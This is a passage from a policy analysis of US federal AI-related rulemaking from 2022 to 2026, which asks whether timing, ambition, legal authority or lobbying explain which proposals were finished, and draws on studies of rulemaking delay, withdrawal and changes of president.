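The president's policy is the best-supported explanation. ASTP/ONC wrote in its proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), that it had always aimed to run the program "in the least burdensome manner that supports an administration's policy goals". A requirement that depends on this kind of discretion is likely to change with the administration.

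ONC also argued that algorithm safety should be handled by the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, and through the non-discrimination rule. But according to Nonalgorithmic, many predictive tools in health records are not subject to device review, so only the non-discrimination rule covers them. Hospitals must still ask whether their tools use traits such as race, and will now depend on contracts with developers for much of the answer.

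### Modest proposals from the last months

Three late proposals would have required little of companies and relied on fairly settled agency powers. If ambition were the main cause of failure, they should have done better than the rest.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the public health insurance program for older and disabled people. About half of its members belong to private plans called Medicare Advantage. On November 26, 2024, 55 days before the inauguration, CMS (2024) proposed mild "guardrails" on these plans' use of AI in its annual rule for them. Plans would have had to ensure that they provided services equitably, whether through people or automated systems, according to the law firm Manatt's *CMS Proposed Rule for Medicare Advantage Plans Details Equity Requirements*. CMS would have added this requirement as a sentence in an existing regulation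 on culturally competent care.

CMS issued the final rule in April 2025 without the AI provision, according to Skilled Nursing News' *CMS Rule Fails to Put Restrictions on Medicare Advantage Plans’ AI Use* (2025). The rule also left out proposed changes to an annual health equity analysis and a proposal to cover anti-obesity drugs, according to AAMC's *CMS Releases CY26 MA Part D Policy and Technical Changes Final Rule*. CMS said it might return to AI in a later rule, so the provision counts as stalled rather than withdrawn.

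CMS kept other provisions from the same late proposal, including protections for patients in hospital, so lateness cannot explain why only some parts survived. The new administration chose among them, and it may have dropped the AI provision because CMS had framed it in terms of equity, which the administration opposed across the government, rather than because the provision dealt with AI.

CMS has since used AI to review treatment requests itself, in a six-state pilot called WISeR. Companies in the pilot use AI to help decide in advance whether Medicare will pay for certain treatments. Nonalgorithmic describes records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. In the first three months, CMS sent compliance demands to four of the six companies over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. In Texas the AI approved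 62% of requests and human review raised that to 84%, so reviewers approved about 58% of the requests the AI had not. The pilot covers traditional Medicare, so it isn't direct evidence about private plans, but it shows that the errors the proposal was meant to prevent are realistic and that CMS can police its own contractors without a rule.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had more time for its proposal on AI-generated phone calls, which it adopted on August 7, 2024. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 already restricts calls that use an artificial voice. Earlier in 2024, the FCC declared that this covers AI-generated voices, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC to Consider Formal Rules for Use of Artificial Intelligence and Robocalls* (2024). The new rule would have also required callers to disclose the AI, both when asking for consent to such calls and during the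 call itself.

No commissioner dissented from the FCC's 2024 proposal on AI-generated calls and texts. The Republican Nathan Simington approved part of it and concurred in the rest, according to the FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024). The last comments were due on October 25, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Sets October Comment Deadlines on NPRM for AI-Generated Calls and Texts*. The FCC then had 87 days before the inauguration, and it did not then need OIRA's approval. It does not appear to have issued a final rule under either president. Partisan conflict is a poor explanation for this, and lack of time is only a partial one. The earlier declaration may have made the rule less urgent.

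The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration published the last of the three proposals on January 15, 2025, five days before the inauguration. It proposed AV STEP, a voluntary framework for automated vehicles. Companies that joined would have given the agency safety data and accepted independent assessments, and in return could have sought exemptions from standards written for cars with human drivers. The agency does not appear to have finished the rule. Industry opposition is an unlikely reason, because manufacturers had wanted an easier route to such exemptions for years. In April 2025 the new administration announced its own framework, which relaxed crash reporting and widened an existing exemption program, so it evidently liked part of the idea but saw no need to finish its predecessor's version.

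### Proposals on disputed legal ground

The FCC's other AI proposal, on political advertising, was much more contentious. *Disclosure and Transparency of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content in Political Advertisements* appeared in the Federal Register on August 5, 2024. Radio and television stations would have had to ask every buyer of political airtime whether an ad contained AI-generated content, and to announce on air when it did, according to CommLawCenter's *FCC Attempts to Regulate Artificial Intelligence in Political Advertising*. Cable and satellite companies would have had similar duties, but the proposal would not have banned any ads.

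The commissioners approved the proposal three to two, along party lines. In *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting*, Carr (2024) linked the proposal to a campaign by the Democratic National Committee and objected to new controls on political speech "at the eleventh hour". The timetable partly supports his complaint, because the second round of comments closed 45 days after publication, less than seven weeks before the election.

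Opponents also disputed the FCC's authority. The free-speech group FIRE told the commission it lacked the power to adopt the rule. Sean Cooksey, then chairman of the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, said the proposal would "sow chaos" and "invade the FEC's jurisdiction". Radio World's *FCC Proposal to Regulate AI-Generated Political Ads Gets the Go-Ahead* reports the FCC's reply that the FEC does not oversee broadcasters and has no authority over state elections or independent campaigns on issues. Carr became FCC chairman in January 2025, and no final rule appears to have followed. Later that year, the commission asked whether state AI laws obstructed its work.

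The FEC, meanwhile, declined to write its own rule. On July 13, 2023, the advocacy group Public Citizen petitioned it to clarify that an existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applied to deceptive AI-generated campaign ads. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* reports that 52 members of Congress supported new rules. On September 19, 2024, 434 days after the petition, the commissioners voted three to one, with two abstentions, against starting a rulemaking, according to Torchinsky and Roberts's *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*. Torchinsky's law firm had filed a comment against the petition.

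The main dispute was over what the ban covers. Cooksey argued that Congress had not given the FEC the power to act as the petition asked. The law forbids candidates and their agents from falsely presenting themselves as speaking for another candidate or party. Opponents read this as a rule about who is behind a message, so a campaign that openly published a fake video of its rival would not break it. Supporters answered that such a video in effect misrepresents the rival as the speaker.

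The commissioners took a smaller step, voting five to one for an interpretive rule, which explains existing law without adding to it. The rule confirmed that the ban is "technology neutral" and therefore covers AI, but it left open how far the ban reaches. Doubt about the FEC's legal power is a better explanation for this outcome than an election, since Biden was still president and the FEC has an equal number of seats for each party. The need for votes from both parties may also have contributed, because bodies with that requirement often fail to act.

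The last of these proposals dealt with AI only indirectly. Data brokers collect and sell personal information, some of which companies use to build or run predictive systems. On December 13, 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed to treat many data brokers as consumer reporting agencies under the 1970 Fair Credit Reporting Act. They would then have needed a legally permitted purpose to sell the data, as credit bureaus do. *CFPB Withdraws Proposed FCRA Data Broker Rule* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, called this an improper extension of the act.

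The CFPB withdrew its proposed rule on data brokers on May 15, 2025, 115 days after the inauguration (*Protecting Americans From Harmful Data Broker Practices (Regulation V)*, 2025). The bureau said the draft no longer matched its reading of the Fair Credit Reporting Act and noted commenters' doubts about its authority, according to NASCUS's *CFPB withdrawal of the proposed rule on Harmful Data Broker Practices*. It did not have to prove the proposal unlawful to withdraw it. The same day, it withdrew two other proposals from the last days of the Biden administration, according to Goodwin's *Busy Month for CFPB With Rules Rescinded and Guidance Withdrawn* (2025). Neither was about AI, which suggests that the new leadership was clearing out late proposals in general.

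### The federal record

The table covers new federal obligations on AI, or on the chips and data it depends on, plus the voluntary vehicle program and the FEC petition. It omits repeals and minor amendments. The months run from publication, or from the first formal step, to the end of the presidential term, rounded to the nearest month.

| Rule | Proposed | Months left | Scope | Legal basis | Outcome by December 2026 |
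|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination in clinical tools (HHS) | August 4, 2022 | 30 | Health programs with federal funding | Affordable Care Act, express power | Finished May 2024; AI section in force |
| Model cards, HTI-1 (ONC) | April 2023 | 21 | Certified health-record software | General certification power | Finished January 2024; repeal takes effect December 28, 2026 |
| Automated home valuations (six agencies) | June 21, 2023 | 19 | Mortgage lenders and issuers of mortgage securities | Dodd-Frank Act, express order | Finished August 2024; appears to be in force |
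| Deepfakes in campaign ads (FEC) | Petition of July 13, 2023 | 18 | Federal campaigns | Ban on fraudulent misrepresentation, disputed | Refused September 2024 |
| Predictive data analytics (Securities and Exchange Commission) | August 9, 2023 | 17 | Brokers and investment advisers | Securities laws, disputed | Withdrawn June 2025 |
| Identity checks on cloud customers (Commerce) | January 29, 2024 | 12 | American cloud providers | Emergency economic powers | Stalled |
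| AI in political ads (FCC) | August 5, 2024 | 6 | Broadcasters, cable and satellite | Communications Act, disputed | Apparently stalled |
| AI-generated calls (FCC) | September 10, 2024 | 4 | Callers using AI voices or texts | Telephone Consumer Protection Act | Apparently stalled |
| Reports on large models (Commerce) | September 11, 2024 | 4 | Up to 15 companies | Defense Production Act, disputed | Stalled |
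| AI in private Medicare plans (CMS) | November 26, 2024 | 2 | Medicare Advantage plans | Medicare law | Left out of the final rule, April 2025 |
| Data brokers (CFPB) | December 13, 2024 | 1 | Sellers of personal data | Fair Credit Reporting Act, disputed | Withdrawn May 2025 |
| Automated vehicles, AV STEP (road-safety agency) | January 15, 2025 | 0 | Companies that volunteer | Vehicle safety law | Apparently stalled |
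| AI Diffusion Rule (Commerce) | January 15, 2025, as an interim final rule | 0 | Chip exports worldwide, some model weights | Export Control Reform Act | Never enforced; rescinded November 2026 |
| Chip due diligence (Commerce) | January 16, 2025, as an interim final rule | 0 | Chip manufacturers and packagers | Export Control Reform Act | In force, since tightened |
| "AI Action Plan Implementation" (Commerce) | Sent to OIRA February 26, 2026 | 35 | Chip exports worldwide | Export Control Reform Act | Withdrawn March 2026 |
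| Remote access to chips (Commerce) | November 19, 2026, as an interim final rule | 26 | Data centers serving Chinese firms, among others | Export Control Reform Act | In force |

### Ambition against timing

Biden administration agencies put eleven of these rules out for public comment before trying to finish them. They finished three of the four proposed with at least 17 months left in the administration's term, and none of the seven proposed later. If the three finished rules had been randomly distributed among the eleven, the chance of all three being in the early group would have been 4 in 165, or about 2.4%.

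A proposal's ambition predicts its outcome much less well than its timing does. HTI-1 reached most American hospitals and created a new kind of duty, yet ONC finished it in about nine months. Among the late proposals, the mild ones on Medicare plans, phone calls and vehicles fared no better than the contested ones on political ads and data brokers. The main counterexample is the Securities and Exchange Commission's proposal, which was ambitious and failed despite coming fairly early.

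The comment periods on the Medicare, data-broker and vehicle proposals ran past inauguration day, so only the next administration could finish them. The agencies may have published them anyway to leave a record, to satisfy supporters or in the hope that their successors would agree.

Timing does not fully explain which rules survived. CMS kept other parts of its Medicare rule, and Commerce kept its due-diligence rule on chips even though it appeared a day after the AI Diffusion Rule. In both cases, new officials judged late work by its content. Lateness seems to matter mainly because new officials then decide a rule's fate, which puts it in danger if they dislike what it does. By contrast, the FEC's refusal and the withdrawal of the March 2026 chip draft happened without any change of president.

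The effect of legal authority is harder to separate from that of timing. All three finished rules came early and rested on powers that few people disputed. The late proposals on phone calls, Medicare plans and vehicles also had reasonably firm legal authority but went unfinished, which suggests that firm authority is not enough to get a late rule finished. There is no case of an early rule with weak authority that succeeded. Agencies may finish rules with firm authority sooner because their lawyers have less to worry about, in which case authority would partly explain why some rules are on time.

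A finished rule also takes longer to undo. The CFPB withdrew its data-broker proposal 115 days after the inauguration. ONC's repeal of the model cards will take effect 707 days after the inauguration, because the office had to propose the repeal, take comments and answer them. Hospitals will have the cards until then. ONC's rule is the only one of the three finished rules whose AI provisions the new administration has repealed. It rested on broad agency discretion and dealt directly with AI developers, but three rules are too few to show which of those features mattered.

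The numbers also depend on which rules are counted. Two of the eleven are only loosely AI rules, because the health non-discrimination rule covers far more than AI and the data-broker proposal never directly regulated it. Without them, the agencies finished two of three early rules and none of six late ones, and the probability of such a split arising by chance rises to about 8%. Counting every small provision or guidance document on AI would also change the totals. Judgments about which rules were ambitious could be biased too, because they are made after the outcomes are known.

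Even the 2.4% figure overstates the strength of the evidence, because the calculation treats the rules as separate trials. The 2024 election left all the unfinished rules to the same new president, who had promised to deregulate. If Kamala Harris had won, several of the seven late proposals might now be law, and the same table would have made timing look unimportant.

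## Large-sample studies of delay, withdrawal and changes of president

Agencies leave many ordinary rules unfinished, and new presidents routinely drop some of the rules they inherit. Eleven proposals from one presidency are therefore not enough to tell whether AI rules are unusually likely to stall or be withdrawn. Researchers have measured how long rules take and how often agencies withdraw them, which gives a rough base rate for comparison.

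### How long ordinary rules take

GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) examined 16 rules that four agencies finished between January 2006 and May 2008. GAO chose them at random from offices dealing with health, safety and the environment, plus the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for comparison. The rules took just over four years on average, counting from when the agency began work. The SEC averaged just over one year, the Department of Transportation just over three, the Environmental Protection Agency five and a half, and the Food and Drug Administration seven. The slowest rule, on drug labels for physicians, took nearly 14 years.

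On average, the agencies spent a little over two and a half years preparing each proposal before publishing it, and about 1.6 years turning it into a final rule. President Biden signed his executive order on AI 448 days before his term ended. An agency that started a rule from nothing that day and worked at the average pace GAO found would still have been preparing its proposal when his term ended.

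GAO warned that its sample does not represent all agencies or all rules. The sample also includes only finished rules, so it cannot show how long agencies work on rules they never complete. Officials told GAO that rules on complex or novel subjects take longer, but GAO found that a rule's size and complexity did not explain most of the variation in how long rules took, and some minor rules took as long as major ones.

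Other estimates are lower, mainly because they measure from a later starting point. O'Connell's *Political Cycles of Rulemaking* (2008) measured the time from proposal to final rule at ten agencies, using the Unified Agenda, a twice-yearly list of the rules that agencies are working on. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports a study by the advocacy group Public Citizen that counted from a rule's first appearance on the agenda. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* gives a median, which a few very slow rules raise much less than they would raise an average.

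| Source | Rules | Start of the clock | Time to final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | 16 finished rules, 2006–08 | Agency begins work | Average just over 4 years |
| Public Citizen | Economically significant rules | First listing on the agenda | Average about 2.5 years |
| O'Connell | Finished rules at ten agencies, 1983–2003 | Proposal | Averages from 244 days (Commerce) to 761 days (HHS) |
| Cato Institute | Rules from many agencies | Proposal | Median 13 months |

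Differences between agencies are at least as large as differences between studies. The Cato Institute found that the office running Medicare took a median of just over a year per rule, while the Occupational Safety and Health Administration finished only four rules in the period studied and took a decade on average. The institute's explanation is that the safety agency expects industry to fight almost everything it does, and so proceeds very deliberately. Public Citizen found that rules took longer, more than four years on average, when an agency first published an advance notice, which is an early request for information. Legal Planet points out that the notice may cause the delay, or agencies may simply use it for difficult subjects.

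Agencies also issue rules faster under explicit commands from Congress than under broad grants of power, according to a study of nearly 350 statutes over four decades summarized in Poliscidata's *How Congressional Delegation Shapes How Fast Agencies Regulate*. In one exception among the AI cases, regulators took almost 13 years to propose the home-valuation standards that Congress had ordered.

### Whether procedure is to blame

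Many legal scholars blame slow rulemaking on the procedure itself. McGarity's *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992) argued that extra procedures, required analyses and outside reviews had made rulemaking so burdensome that agencies were looking for ways around it. He and others call this "ossification". In the Center for Progressive Reform's *The Human Cost of Regulatory Ossification*, McGarity traced it to analytical requirements added by presidents and Congress, and to judges' "hard look" at each rule, which forces agencies to defend its technical basis at length.

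If McGarity is right, AI rules should face serious delays, because their technical basis is easy to dispute and their benefits are hard to measure. His prediction that agencies would avoid notice-and-comment rulemaking fits the Commerce Department's use of interim final rules for chips, although an exemption from Congress made that route unusually easy.

Jason and Susan Yackee, of the University of Wisconsin, tested the argument on large samples and mostly rejected it. In *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), they used data on all active rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that agencies issued many rules, fairly quickly. Procedural constraints even seemed to speed rules up, although this effect may weaken or reverse as a proposal ages. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) examined the same question for 1950 to 1990. In a conference paper, *Delay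 In Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2012), they again found no sign that procedure systematically hampered agencies.

*Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, the GW Regulatory Studies Center's reply to the Yackees, disputes their standard for judging speed. It proposes asking people who know an agency's subject how long is too long, and says that a great many of them consider ossification a serious problem. That is a reasonable test of whether delay does harm, but experts who want more regulation may blame procedure for delays that have other causes.

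The two sides also measure different things. Measuring from the proposal leaves out the earlier work, which took more than half the time in GAO's cases. If stricter procedure leads agencies to prepare more thoroughly before they publish a proposal, the time from proposal to final rule could shrink while the whole process grows longer. This might explain the Yackees' odd finding that constraints speed rules up.

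O'Connell found that nine of the ten agencies she examined averaged less than two years from proposal to final rule, and that agencies published more than 690 proposals in almost every year she studied. She concluded that rulemaking was not greatly ossified, but noted that nobody knows how many rules agencies would write if the process were easier. Agencies may be finishing routine rules and avoiding hard ones.

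The evidence on White House review does not help the critics either. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes a 1992 analysis of 150 EPA rules by Neil Kerwin and Scott Furlong, who found barely any meaningful link between that review and how long a rule took to complete. None of this work covers the changes to White House review since 2025, but it does suggest that procedure alone does not explain the AI failures well. The rule requiring model cards for health software supports that view, because a health agency took it from proposal to final text in about nine months.

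### Rulemaking around elections

Agencies finish more rules when a president is about to leave. O'Connell compared the number of rules that her ten agencies finished between November 1 and January 19 of each year from 1983 to 2002. Controlling for the party in power and other factors, she found that they finished roughly 42% more rules in those weeks of a president's last year than in the same weeks of other years (the coefficient was 0.353, and e^0.353 is about 1.42).

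The rush is greater for economically significant rules. GAO found that agencies under Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama published about 2.5 times more of them in transition periods than in comparable periods. The figure for Trump's first term was 2.6 after GAO excluded rules on COVID-19. In the rush, 37 of the 131 such final rules that GAO examined from Trump's administration either missed a Congressional Review Act deadline or were never sent to Congress or GAO as the act requires.

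After a change of president, agencies often drop unfinished rules. In August 1992, the Transportation Department proposed to loosen limits on truck drivers' hours, which drew 67,922 comments and petition signatures. The Clinton administration scrapped the proposal two weeks after taking office. In O'Connell's data, withdrawals by cabinet departments peaked in 1995, after Republicans won Congress, and again in 2001 and 2002, after George W. Bush became president.

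Her statistical results are less clear than those peaks suggest. A change of party control in Congress roughly doubled withdrawals the following year (coefficient 0.677). For a change of party in the White House, the coefficient was −0.217, with a standard error of 0.639. The 95% range therefore runs from about three quarters fewer withdrawals to nearly three times as many, which is consistent with new presidents having a large effect or none.

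O'Connell had few cases to study, since the White House changed parties only twice in those 20 years. She also cautioned that her result for Congress came mainly from the 1994 election. Her data cannot rule out that new administrations end rules, but they do not support assuming that every new president withdraws pending rules in bulk. Some proposals survive a change of president but take longer to finish. In related work, O'Connell and Jacob Gersen found that a change of party control after a proposal lengthened the process for rules that agencies eventually finished and shortened it for those they withdrew.

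Potter (2017), in *Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking*, argues that agencies also choose when to act. They hurry to lock in a rule when the political climate is favorable and stall when it is not, hoping for friendlier overseers. If so, delay is a tactic as well as a result of burdensome procedure. In *The Strategic Calculus of Bureaucratic Delay*, Potter describes this tactic as one of several ways officials protect rules from demands for change.

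Potter's argument makes it harder to compare early and late AI rules. If agencies held back the proposals likely to provoke Congress or the courts, the late ones would have failed more often even with more time. An agency might also have held a draft until after the 2024 election, hoping for a friendlier president. The public record does not show whether either happened with AI.

### What a new administration can do

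Relatively few rules awaiting publication are withdrawn under the regulatory freeze that new presidents usually impose. Febrizio (2022) counted 18 documents, mostly notices, that the Biden administration withdrew in 2021 after the Federal Register had put them on display but before it had published them. In *Quantifying the Effects of Humane Society v. Department of Agriculture*, Febrizio classified the final rules that agencies withdrew in this way in 2017 and 2021 combined. Seven were significant, four were not, two were exempt from White House review, and he could not classify another four.

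The next step is to delay rules that are final but have not taken effect. *Presidential Transitions: The New Rules* (Davis Noll and Revesz, 2022) reports that President Reagan delayed as many as 119 rules and that later presidents generally limited their delays to 60 days. In 2017 the Trump administration went further and suspended rules that had taken effect but did not yet require companies to comply. Courts often struck down those suspensions. The AI Diffusion Rule also took effect four months before companies had to comply, but in 2025 the Commerce Department simply announced that it would not enforce the rule.

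The Biden administration also relied heavily on delays in 2021, though it usually took comments or gave a legal justification. For example, the health department postponed a rule on cheaper insulin for 60 days without a comment period, then proposed delaying it four more months and gave the public five days to respond. New administrations also ask judges to pause lawsuits over their predecessors' rules, which prevents a court from upholding a rule that the government wants to repeal.

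Withdrawal is simpler because an agency can usually drop a proposal without asking for comments. No reliable government-wide count of withdrawals exists for 2017, 2021 or 2025, and the year of a withdrawal can be misleading. In one notice, the Department of Justice withdrew 16 published proposals and early notices, along with 38 planned rules. One of the proposals dated from January 2007. In a tally by year, these withdrawals would look like a surge in deregulation, even though some of the rules had long been dormant.

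Outgoing administrations withdraw rules too. *Biden-Harris Administration Withdraws Significant Proposed Rules*, published by the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, describes Biden's agencies dropping some of their proposals shortly before he left office. Its author welcomed the withdrawals and noted that unfinished proposals typically stay pending for the new administration. Such a withdrawal would count as the old administration's decision even if the election had prompted it.

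#### Cancellation by Congress

Trump signed 38 of the 42 Congressional Review Act resolutions that had become law by December 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Trump signs more Congressional Review Act resolutions in 2025* (2025). Most attempts fail even in a favorable year. Members of Congress introduced 67 resolutions in 2017, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. In 2021, Democrats targeted six Trump-era policies and cancelled three.

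*The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025*, by Jones and Revesz in The Regulatory Review, breaks down that year's 22 cancellations. Eighteen concerned the environment, and none concerned AI. Agencies had submitted thirteen of the cancelled rules in the normal way during the lookback window, including five under court-ordered deadlines that advocacy groups had won. The other nine cancellations covered three California vehicle waivers and six federal land plans. The oldest plan dated from April 2022, according to the accompanying table, Jones and Revesz's *Congressional Review Act Resolutions Signed in 2025* (2026).

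During the lookback window, Biden's agencies issued more than 100 major rules that were not subject to consent decrees, and Congress cancelled only two of them, fewer than the window's reputation would suggest. Revesz credits OIRA, which assessed each rule's chances before letting it go forward. He ran OIRA at the time, so he is judging his own work. If he is right, the low cancellation rate also reflects the rules that OIRA held back. The rate cannot show that a frontier-AI rule finished in December 2024 would have had a 98% chance of surviving.

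#### Repeal quotas

Trump's 2017 quota required agencies to find two rules to repeal for each new one. Biden abolished it on his first day, and in 2025 Trump brought back a stricter version requiring ten. The government's *Regulatory Reform Report* for fiscal 2025 lists 646 deregulatory actions and five significant regulatory ones, a ratio of 129 to 1. Only 218 of the 646 changed the Code of Federal Regulations, and counting only those lowers the ratio to about 43 to 1. Both ratios are inflated because they compare deregulatory actions of any size with significant new rules only. Still, an agency that wants to write an AI rule now has to find others to remove.

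| Tool | 2017 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze on new rules | Yes | Yes; 18 documents pulled back before publication | Yes; no comparable count |
| Delay of final rules | 60 days or more, including some rules already in effect | 60 days, sometimes extended by months or years | Agencies told to consider 60 days |
| Withdrawal of proposals | No reliable total | No reliable total | No reliable total |
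| Cancellation by Congress | 16, including 2018 | 3 | 22, and one more in 2026 |
| Repeal quota | Two for one | Abolished | Ten for one; 646 deregulatory actions in fiscal 2025 |

Davis Noll and Revesz conclude that these tools leave a one-term president about two years to make major policies last. Later policies risk a quick reversal because lawsuits and compliance dates will still be pending when the successor takes office. The record on AI rules only partly fits this estimate. Biden's agencies finished none of their AI rules in his first two years, yet the health non-discrimination rule and the home-valuation rule have both outlasted his presidency, and ONC took almost two years to remove the model cards. But neither surviving rule was a priority target, so the two-year estimate seems more plausible for a contested rule on frontier AI.

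### How long executive orders last

Presidents have formally revoked about a quarter of executive orders. In *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, Thrower (2017) studied how long orders last using survival analysis, which estimates the chance that an order ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. This method can include recent orders without assuming that they will last forever. Thrower explained the survival of orders mainly by political power.

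*Executive Action That Lasts* repeated and extended this work on orders from 1937 to 2021. A change of party in the White House tended to trigger revocations, mainly of orders whose continuing effects a later president could still change. Orders with immediate consequences, such as those releasing or moving government property or staff, were about nine percentage points less likely to be revoked. A later president gains little by revoking an order that has already been carried out.

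The three-quarters figure is therefore a poor guide to orders on AI policy. Biden's order of October 2023 told agencies to collect information and write rules over several years, and a president from a new party tends to revoke orders of that kind. Revoking it could not undo the survey that Commerce had already sent to AI developers under the order.

Survival on paper also overstates an order's influence. Both studies count formal revocations, but a president can also amend, replace or ignore an order. Trump's 2021 order on identity checks for cloud customers survived Biden's entire presidency and still has not produced a final rule.

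New presidents have differed in how many of their predecessors' executive orders they revoke. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's in his first year, Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's on taking office in 2017. The data end before Trump's second term, in which he had signed 217 orders by Thanksgiving 2025, almost as many as in his whole first term. If a Democrat wins the 2028 election, the new presidency will be a much larger test of how well orders survive.

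### Whether AI proposals failed more often than others

None of these studies compares AI proposals with other proposals of the same age, but O'Connell's averages allow a rough check on the eleven proposals by Biden's agencies. The table compares the time each agency had before the inauguration with the time it typically took to finish a rule between 1983 and 2003.

| Proposal | Days before the inauguration | Agency's average, in days | Finished in time? |
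|---|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination in clinical tools (HHS) | 900 | 761 | Yes, in 641 |
| Model cards (HHS) | About 640 | 761 | Yes, in about 270 |
| Home valuations (six agencies) | 579 | No figure | Yes, in 413 |
| Predictive data analytics (SEC) | 530 | 331 | No |
| Cloud identity checks (Commerce) | 357 | 244 | No |
| AI in political ads (FCC) | 168 | 719 | No |
| AI-generated calls (FCC) | 132 | 719 | No |
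| Reports on large models (Commerce) | 131 | 244 | No |
| AI in private Medicare plans (HHS) | 55 | 761 | No |
| Data brokers (CFPB) | 38 | No figure | No |
| Automated vehicles (Transportation) | 5 | 555 | No |

Six of the eight unfinished proposals had far less time than an average rule needs. O'Connell gives no average for the CFPB, but 38 days is well below the shortest average for any agency she covers. At their historical pace, the agencies would have finished three of the proposals before the inauguration, or four counting the home-valuation rule. They finished three. On this rough measure, AI proposals did not do noticeably worse than ordinary ones.

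The two real anomalies are the SEC's proposal on predictive data analytics and Commerce's on cloud customers, which both failed despite having at least 100 days more than their agency's average. Commerce's average may be too short to be a fair standard for the cloud proposal, because the department also writes many short, routine rules, such as those on fishing. The SEC's failure is harder to attribute to a lack of time, which fits the earlier impression that its proposal was unusually contentious.

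Some proposals that look abandoned may only be slow. By early December 2026, the FCC's two AI proposals were 852 and 816 days old, not far beyond the commission's old average of 719 days. Two rules in GAO's sample took more than four years to go from proposal to final text. The commission's current chairman voted against the proposal on political ads, so its prospects are poor, but age alone is no reason to rule out the one on phone calls.

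The comparison has serious weaknesses. O'Connell's averages are more than 20 years old, mix trivial rules with major ones, and exclude all proposals that agencies never finished. The Unified Agenda is also incomplete. About 70% of the rules proposed from 1983 to 2014 did not appear in it beforehand.

The sample is also very small. Finishing three of eleven proposals is compatible with an underlying success rate anywhere from 6% to 61%, even if each proposal's fate was independent of the others, which it was not. AI rules could be much less likely than average to be finished, or somewhat more likely, and the record would not look visibly different.

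We therefore cannot tell from the available data whether AI proposals fail more often than other proposals. A proper test would take every proposal the same agencies published in the same months, classify each by cost and legal basis, and follow them all to the same date. The Federal Register and the Unified Agenda contain most of the information needed, but nobody appears to have done this for the Biden years.

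## Public comments and lobbying

Companies, advocacy groups and individuals try to change rules through written comments, which are public, and through meetings, lobbying and campaign donations, which are mostly less visible. Two of the AI proposals failed even though there was ample time to finish them at their agency's usual pace. One came from the SEC, which regulates stockbrokers and investment advisers. The industry criticized that proposal heavily, so it is a good test of whether comments can stop a rule.

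### The SEC's proposal on predictive data analytics

Firms that sell or recommend investments often have interests that conflict with their customers'. According to the SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023), an adviser who earns a percentage of the assets under management has a reason to encourage clients to move money from a retirement plan into an account with the adviser. A broker who earns commissions has a reason to encourage frequent trading. The SEC argued that software could spread such conflicts much faster than a human salesperson. An algorithm might come to recommend whatever earned the firm most and send that advice to many customers at once through a chatbot or phone notifications. The firm might not notice, because many AI models are hard to interpret.

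SEC commissioners voted three to two on July 26, 2023, to propose a rule, with Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda dissenting, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *SEC Proposes New Rules With Heightened Conflict of Interest Standards* (2023). The rule would have required firms to look for conflicts of interest in the technology they used to interact with investors. If a conflict put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's, the firm would have had to eliminate it or neutralize its effects, and keep records showing it had done so, according to then-SEC chair Gary Gensler's *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics*.

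The proposal covered any technology that would "optimize for, predict, guide, forecast, or direct" investors' behavior or results. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *SEC Proposes New Rules Targeting Use of Predictive Data Analytics* notes that this included algorithms in general. The SEC's list of technologies ranged from large language models to lookup tables, which match an input to a stored value. The SEC was concerned about app design as well as advice, since an app's design can nudge customers to trade in a hurry.

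The proposal was also stricter than existing rules, which in many cases let firms disclose or reduce a conflict instead of removing it. Chief Investment Officer's *SEC Proposes New Conflict of Interest Regime for Predictive Technology* notes that the new rule would not have accepted disclosure as a substitute. In its analysis of alternatives, the SEC considered milder versions, including a standard disclosure form and an exemption from testing for technologies that use large datasets if the firm had no reason to think the data favored it.

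Trade groups for investment funds and advisers objected to the proposal's breadth. According to the trade publication Fund Directions, they warned that the wording could put ordinary Excel tools in the same category as the most sophisticated AI. That reading was reasonable, because the proposal mentioned lookup tables. Karl Paulson-Egbert, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, called the proposal "underbaked". Other critics had more basic objections, which better drafting would have been less likely to resolve. On the day of the vote, InvestmentNews' *SEC proposal would require brokers, advisors to remediate conflicts* (2023) quoted a critic who saw a "hostility toward technology" in the 243-page document.

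Gensler responded to the negative comments by promising to propose a new version of the rule that addressed complaints about its breadth, according to the securities law blog freewritings.law. No new version appeared. Comments had closed on October 10, 2023, 468 days before the inauguration, so the SEC had time to write one. It could also have reopened the comment period on the old proposal, a quicker option that the law firm Proskauer notes it used for other proposals several times in those years. But in June 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the SEC's rules on private funds and narrowly interpreted a legal power that the AI proposal also relied on.

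On June 12, 2025, the SEC withdrew the proposal along with thirteen others, on subjects such as cybersecurity, exchange fees and shareholder votes. Its withdrawal notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), states that any future action would need a new proposal. *One Fell Swoop*, by the law firm Carlton Fields, connects the withdrawals to President Trump's regulatory freeze and adds that fifteen members of Congress had urged the SEC to drop several rules. Peirce and Uyeda, who had voted against the AI proposal in 2023, were still commissioners.

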